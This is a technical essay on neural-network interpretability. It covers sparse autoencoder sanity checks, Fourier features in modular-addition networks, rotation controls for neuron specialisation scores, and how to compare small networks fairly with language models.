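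Later work has found measures that separate trained models from random ones. Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a random GPT-2 and found that the share of stable latents fell sharply, although explanation scores could still be high. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches a model's raw coordinates for features without training an autoencoder. In randomly initialised versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, none of the 175 features it looked for reached the required score.

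Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the transformer. On Gemma 2 2B, they compared ordinary autoencoders with ones whose decoder directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The restricted autoencoders had an average explanation score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and did as well or better at editing facts such as which country a city is in.

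The autoencoders could still learn a lot under this restriction. A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any given direction perpendicular to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. That is far closer than a random direction would come.

Freezing the decoder completely is a better test. In one type of autoencoder, this lowered explained variance from 0.85 to 0.58, and in another it lowered the editing score from about 0.73 to about 0.6. Identifying a concept from a single latent worked equally well with or without freezing, with an accuracy of 0.70 at one sparsity level. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance, so success at this kind of probing is weak evidence that the autoencoder has learned the network's own features.

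Korznikov and colleagues also created data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, each of the four autoencoder designs explained 71 per cent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all of them common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that an autoencoder has learned the true directions. The researchers didn't test transcoders.

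### Testing a feature chosen in advance

Supervised methods look for the part of activation space that represents a given property. Unlike a linear probe, distributed alignment search also tests whether the model uses what the method finds. The researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in the property and replaces part of the first activation vector with the corresponding part of the second:

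x_new = x₁ + RᵀR(x₂ − x₁).

The rows of R are perpendicular unit vectors, and training adjusts them until the swap changes the model's output as the researcher's hypothesis predicts. If we rotate the activations by Q, replacing R with RQᵀ gives the same result, so the method doesn't depend on the native axes. The number of rows needed shows how compactly the layer represents the property.

A successful swap can still be misleading. Suppose direction a varies with the property but has no effect on the output, while direction b affects the output but never varies on ordinary inputs. If the two inputs' activations differ by 2a, swapping along (a + b)/√2 changes the activations by a + b. The output changes because of b, although the model doesn't normally use b for this property. Testing a and b separately would reveal the problem.

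The table compares the methods. "Common scaling" means multiplying all activations by the same number.

| Measure | What leaves it unchanged | Can it detect specialisation? | What it adds that is not in the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension, effective rank | Rotation, common scaling | No | Only the choice of inputs |
| Linear CKA, RSA with ordinary distances | Rotation, common scaling | No | The choice of inputs and of a second layer |
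| Procrustes distance | Rotation | No | A rotation fitted between two layers |
| Independent component analysis | Any invertible linear map | Yes, in directions it finds | The assumption of independent, non-Gaussian sources |
| Varimax | Rotation, common scaling | Yes, in directions it finds | The number of components kept, and a preference for heavy tails |
| Sparse autoencoder, transcoder | Rotation, though training with Adam may depend on the axes | Yes, in learned latents | Dictionary size, required sparsity, random seed |
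| Distributed alignment search | Rotation, with the same caveat about training | Only for the chosen property | A hypothesis, labelled pairs of inputs, the size of the subspace |

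## What can be concluded when a small algorithmic network is compared with a large language model?

The hidden neurons of a small network trained on modular addition can look almost perfectly specialised, while many MLP neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things. Comparing the two networks' average specialisation scores doesn't establish that larger networks specialise less, because the scores usually come from different layers, features and training methods. A random direction would also score far higher in one network than in the other.

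### Adding on a circle

A network that has learned addition modulo p places each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/p, where the whole number k is the frequency. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and sums that differ by p land on the same point. The network gives each candidate answer c a logit proportional to cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which is highest when c is the correct remainder.

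With only one frequency, a small error can make a wrong answer score highest. For p = 113 and k = 1, the cosine is 1 for the correct answer and 0.998 for its neighbours. Averaging it with the cosine for k = 10 lowers the best wrong answer to 0.924, which makes the margin about 50 times larger.

To see what one neuron contributes, write w for 2πk/p. In a simple version of the network, the neuron's value before its nonlinearity is

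cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ),

where the phase φ is the shift of the neuron's wave. Squaring this value produces a term with cos(w(a + b) + 2φ), which depends on the sum a + b. A ReLU has a similar effect. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a network with 512 ReLU neurons on addition modulo 23 and then replaced the ReLU with a square. The network still got every sum right. With a straight line or a cube instead, accuracy fell to about 4 per cent, which is chance level.

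If the neuron's output weight for answer c is cos(wc + 2φ), its contribution to that answer's logit is proportional to

cos²(w(a − b)/2) × [cos(w(a + b − c)) + 2 cos(wc + 2φ) + cos(w(a + b + c) + 4φ)].

Only the first term in the brackets favours the correct answer. The other two depend on φ and cancel if many neurons share the frequency and have evenly spread phases.

Yip and colleagues found that the output phase was almost exactly twice the input phase in their trained transformer. For one frequency, the gaps between neighbouring phases had a mean of 0.054 and a standard deviation of 0.049. Gaps between random points on a circle would also have a standard deviation close to their mean. Training therefore seems to fix each neuron's frequency but set its phase at random.

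A frequency score should not depend on a neuron's phase, φ. The cosine alone would explain cos²φ of the variance of a perfect single-frequency neuron, or half on average. The inverse participation ratio can have a similar problem. With real sines and cosines, a pure wave scores cos⁴φ + sin⁴φ, which averages ¾ over all phases. With complex exponentials, which split every real wave into two equal parts, it always scores ½, close to the averages in *Grokking vs. Learning*. Adding the power of the sine and cosine at each frequency before computing the score removes the ambiguity.

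### Why a neuron settles on one frequency

*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training won't necessarily find waves just because they can solve the task. Their ability to solve it also doesn't explain why a neuron would hold one wave instead of a mixture.

Part of the explanation is that single-frequency neurons make the best use of limited weights. In *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) study which networks, given a limit on total weight size, separate the correct answer from the others by the largest margin. They prove that, in a wide enough network, every neuron of such a solution has a single frequency. For sums of two numbers, 4(p − 1) neurons are enough, or 448 for p = 113. The theorem leaves the input phases largely free, since they only have to add up to the output phase. In an experiment with sums of four numbers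 modulo 47, each of the 2,944 trained neurons had nearly all its power at one frequency. The theorem uses a power as the activation function and an unusual measure of weight size, and it doesn't explain how training reaches the best solution.

He and colleagues studied training in a network with a quadratic activation and small random starting weights. At first, the frequencies inside a neuron grow independently. Let α and β be the strengths of one frequency in the neuron's input and output weights, and let D be the difference between its output phase and twice its input phase. To a first approximation, this frequency lowers the loss by an amount proportional to α²β cos D. A frequency therefore grows faster if it is already strong and D is close to zero.

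If the phases match and α and β stay in proportion, the growth rate is proportional to the square of the frequency's strength. Suppose two frequencies start at 1.1 and 1. By the time the first reaches 110, the second has reached 10, and the first has 99 per cent of their combined power. The random starting weights determine which frequency dominates. When the network has to generalise from part of the data, weight decay later removes most of what remains of the other frequencies.

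*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends this result to all finite groups, including addition modulo p. It proves that each neuron converges with probability one to a single irreducible representation, the general counterpart of a frequency. The proof again assumes a quadratic activation and training on the complete table of sums.

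### Are the neurons special, or would any direction score as well?

In the network of Yip and colleagues, one frequency explains over 96 per cent of most neurons' variance before the ReLU. One frequency also explains over 98 per cent of the variance in most neurons' output weights, and a neuron's two frequencies are almost always the same. They confirmed their findings in another 150 transformers.

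A rotation control shows how much of this score depends on the neurons. Suppose the layer uses five frequencies equally. In a random mix of its neurons, each frequency then explains a fifth of the variance on average. But the score uses whichever frequency is strongest in each direction, so its chance level is higher. The five shares behave like the pieces of a stick broken at four random points, and the longest piece has an average length of

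(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5)/5 = 46 per cent.

The same formula gives the chance level for other numbers of frequencies.

| Equally strong frequencies | Average share of any one frequency | Average share of the strongest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% |
| 5 | 20% | 46% |
| 10 | 10% | 29% |
| 56 (all of them, for p = 113) | 1.8% | 8.2% |

With five frequencies, a random direction scores above 96 per cent with probability 5 × 0.04⁴, or about once in 78,000 draws. If hundreds of neurons score that high, their scores reflect a property of the neurons, not just the small number of frequencies the layer uses.

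The score detects that training has sorted the neurons into groups by frequency, but it doesn't show that each individual axis is special. If a rotation mixes only neurons of the same frequency, each resulting neuron still has that frequency, so the score before the ReLU doesn't change.

A high frequency score in the same network's residual stream would not support even this conclusion without the control. Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi (2026), in *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers*, trained small transformers to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 113. They measured how the stream's power was spread over 6,384 sine–cosine pairs, which cover all combinations of a frequency for a and a frequency for b. They summed the power over all coordinates, so rotating the stream would not change the result.

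In a network trained with AdamW, a single pair held 80 per cent of the power. If the rest were spread over many other pairs, this pair would explain about two-thirds of the variance of a random direction. An average of 66 per cent for the native coordinates would therefore not distinguish them from random directions. With Muon, the strongest pair held 7.9 per cent of the power, so nearly every direction would look unspecialised.

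### One task, many possible scores

Networks trained on the same task can have very different scores, depending on how they were trained. Among networks that solved the task, Janati and colleagues measured an effective number of about 5 sine–cosine pairs with AdamW and 326 with Muon, and the contrast held across five random seeds. As usual, AdamW trained the embeddings and output weights of the Muon networks. The AdamW runs also used much stronger weight decay than the hidden layers of the Muon runs, so the optimiser was not the only difference. But removing normalisation and orthogonalisation from Muon's update lowered the number to about 4, which suggests that the update causes most of the difference in scores.

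The frequencies can also stay the same while the network stops working. In one Muon run, test accuracy fell from 100 to 19 per cent within ten steps. The five strongest frequencies for the sum a + b were the same before and after the drop, and the two distributions of power over such frequencies had a cosine similarity of 0.99. In five similar failures, the researchers traced the damage to a single update of the output weights. A frequency score therefore needs to be reported with the accuracy at the same checkpoint.

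The choice of learning rule also affects how selective neurons are and how many the network uses. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons each on addition modulo 31. In one version, they rescaled the gradients before Adam used them, so that the gradient for every first-layer neuron had the same size. Both versions learned a Fourier-based algorithm.

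| | Ordinary gradients | Equal gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of neurons, from outgoing weights | 154 | 254 |
| Average share of the strongest frequency in a neuron's input weights | 0.667 | 0.884 |
| Test accuracy | 0.998 | 0.976 |

A ReLU neuron's scale is arbitrary and affects the size of its outgoing weights, so Sager and colleagues repeated the count with each neuron's outgoing weights multiplied by its average activation. The effective share of neurons in use still rose, from 34 to 81 per cent.

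Their explanation is that weight decay pulls a neuron's weights towards zero, and the neuron stays in use only if its gradient is large enough relative to that pull. Adam doesn't help neurons with small gradients if the decay term is part of the gradient, because it then rescales both together. AdamW applies the decay separately. In a language model with 30 million parameters, 24 per cent of MLP neurons were nearly unused after training with decay in the gradient, but only 0.9 per cent with AdamW. So two language models of the same size could differ in their average neuron score because of how weight decay was applied.

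A neuron doesn't have to specialise. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, analyses a network with a single ReLU neuron, trained on the full table of sums without weight decay. The neuron is initially active for only one pair of numbers. Training lowers its activation for that pair to zero, after which the neuron receives no gradient. With their means subtracted, its final weights are non-zero multiples of a single spike. A spike contains all frequencies equally, so each frequency has a share of 2/(p − 1), or 1.8 per cent for p = 113. In a second construction, the neuron stays active but memorises one entry of the table, and its weights approach the same even spread across frequencies.

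Both outcomes have a positive probability with random Gaussian starting weights. They don't contradict the proof for finite groups, because a quadratic activation has no region where its gradient stays at zero. The counterexample doesn't cover Adam or random batches, and a single neuron can't solve the task, but it shows why silent and memorising neurons matter for a layer's average. If 80 per cent of neurons score 96 per cent on their weights and the rest score 1.8 per cent, the average of 77 per cent describes neither group.

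A network can also perform well with a low score. In the *Grokking vs. Learning* experiments, networks trained with small starting weights and ten times the usual weight decay became so compressible that deleting 95 per cent of their weights reduced accuracy by only 5 per cent. Their average inverse participation ratio was almost ten times lower than usual.

Two networks also need to be matched on performance before they are compared. Tiwari, Chauhan and Singh (2026), in *Radial Suppression Accelerates Algorithmic Generalization*, report that penalising the length of activation vectors raised the effective rank from 135 to 443 out of 512. However, the network with a rank of 135 had a test accuracy of 1.7 per cent, so this compares a network that memorised its training data with one that learned to add. Like the penalised network, a network with strong weight decay reached 100 per cent accuracy,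 and its rank was 402, so most of the reported difference disappears when both networks can do the task.

### What else differs in a language model

A naive comparison with a language model adds several further differences.

| | Small arithmetic network | Large language model | Effect on a raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Hidden neurons, often before the ReLU | Sometimes the residual stream or MLP output | Only the hidden neurons have axes that the architecture fixes |
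| Activation function | ReLU or a square | Often a gated SiLU | ReLU adds overtones; gates leave signs and scales arbitrary |
| Training | Often strong weight decay and many passes over a small table | Usually AdamW or Muon on a large body of text | Changes the number of frequencies and unused neurons |
| Features per neuron | At most (p − 1)/2 frequencies for hundreds of neurons | Probably far more features than neurons | Each feature explains less of a neuron's variance |
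| Labels | A complete set of frequencies | A list that the researcher guessed | Missing labels lower the score |
| Outliers | Sometimes a very large constant component | Outlier coordinates and extreme first tokens | A few large values can dominate the score |

Frequencies and linguistic labels differ in ways that affect the scores. Sines and cosines can describe any function of a number modulo p, so the frequencies' shares of a neuron's input weights always add up to 100 per cent once the mean is removed. With 56 frequencies, the strongest must have a share of at least about 1.8 per cent. The shares for a list of linguistic labels need not add up to 100 per cent, so the strongest label has no such guaranteed minimum. The fit also gives each frequency two adjustable numbers, one for the sine and one for the cosine, but gives a yes/no label only one.

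Even a complete set of known features can mislead. A common test keeps only the Fourier components that depend on a + b and checks whether the network still answers correctly. Janati and colleagues show that this filter, which also keeps the constant component, is the same as averaging the network's activity over all inputs with the same sum. A lookup table that stores only its training examples becomes perfectly accurate after this averaging, provided that every possible answer occurs in its training data, because the filter itself supplies the structure that the test is supposed to find.

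Small networks can have outliers too. Shortly before the failures in the Muon runs, the mean residual-stream vector had a length of more than 10,000. Anyone who forgot to subtract this constant vector would mostly be measuring it.

Unlike the other rows, the number of features per neuron can be a real difference between the two networks. The multi-purpose neurons found in language models are evidence of this difference. But a language model has far more to represent, so a lower specialisation score could reflect the task rather than the network's size.

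### A comparison with made-up numbers

The scale from the rotation control, (native − random) / (best − random), can serve as an index for comparing networks. The following invented numbers illustrate its use. Each is an average variance explained. The features are frequencies in the small networks and a list of linguistic labels in the language model.

| Invented example | Native | Random | Best | Index |
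|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network A, hidden neurons | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Small network B, hidden neurons | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| Language model, hidden neurons | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| Language model, residual stream | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.05 |

The neurons of network A have raw specialisation scores four and a half times as high as those of the language model, but the two networks are almost equal on the index (0.85 and 0.80). Most of the raw gap arises because the labels explain little of the language model's activity along any axes.

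Network B reverses the order. Its native score is nearly four times that of the language model's neurons, but one frequency dominates the layer, so a random direction scores 0.66. Its neurons score less than a third of the way from chance to the best rotation. The last row compares network A with the language model's residual stream, which is the wrong site to measure. That comparison would suggest a very large gap in specialisation, although the two hidden layers are similarly aligned with their neurons.

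### What the index cannot repair

The index corrects for the chance level and for a ceiling that is low in every basis, but it doesn't measure how many meanings a neuron has. In the invented example, the language model has an index of 0.80 although the labels explain only 20 per cent of an average neuron's variance. If a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, no set of perpendicular axes can match them all, so the best score in any basis is low. The index can then be close to 1 even if every neuron responds to many features.

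A high index means only that the neurons are well aligned with the labelled features, which may not be representative of the unlabelled ones.

If the search for the best rotation stops too early or overfits, the best score is too low and the index too high. Both errors are more likely in a large layer because the rotation has more free parameters. A rotation of 512 neurons has about 131,000, while a rotation of the 14,336 hidden neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B has about 103 million. This biases the comparison towards a higher index for the larger network.

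The index becomes unstable when the best and random scores are close. With a native score of 0.05, a random score of 0.04 and a best score of 0.06, the index is 0.5. An error of 0.005 in the native score would move the index to 0.25 or 0.75.

A comparison that takes these problems into account could follow seven steps:

1. Measure the same site in both networks, preferably the MLP hidden neurons just after the nonlinearity and any gate.
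2. Use several training runs of the small network, and only checkpoints that solve held-out examples. Report the optimiser and the type of weight decay.
3. Choose the features and the formula before looking at the scores. Use the same formula in both networks, and treat the sine and cosine of a frequency as one feature.
4. Leave out the first token of each text, subtract each neuron's mean and divide by its standard deviation. Report silent neurons separately.
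5. Compute the native score, the scores of at least 99 random rotations and the best score on inputs that played no part in choosing features or axes. Publish all three along with the index, and show how the scores are distributed over neurons.
6. Remove neurons to find out how many of them a behaviour needs.
7. Train networks in between that change one thing at a time, such as a modular-addition transformer with gated neurons, or a language model as small as the arithmetic network. Without them, a difference in the index could come from the task, the architecture or the optimiser just as well as from size.
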